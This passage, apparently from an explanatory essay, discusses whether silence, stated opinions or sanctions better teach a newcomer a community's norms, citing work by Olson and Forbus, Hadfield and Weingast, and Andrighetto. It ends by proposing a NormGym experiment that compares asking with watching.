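How strongly the silence counts against the rule depends on how often people in this office object to anything. She could learn that by watching, or a colleague could tell her that everyone hates music but nobody will say so. In the last row, the silence is no evidence against the rule. On Olson and Forbus's view, the office may well have a norm that its members are too polite to enforce. But on Hadfield and Weingast's definition, a rule that never draws a reaction isn't one of the office's norms, whatever people think of it.

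There is some evidence that communities themselves do better when they use both signals. Tzeng and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Giulia Andrighetto and colleagues, who found that punishment combined with an explicit statement of the norm led to higher and more stable cooperation among human participants and in simulations. The study did not measure how accurately a newcomer could identify the norm.

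None of the experiments described here gave the same learner a community's opinions in one condition and its sanctions in another. Researchers could fairly easily adapt NormGym to do this. Its agents could answer a newcomer's questions instead of displaying red crosses, or do both, and some could answer vaguely or wrongly. Researchers could then measure how many honest answers teach a newcomer as much as one penalty, and how many members must be unreliable before a newcomer does better by watching than by asking.
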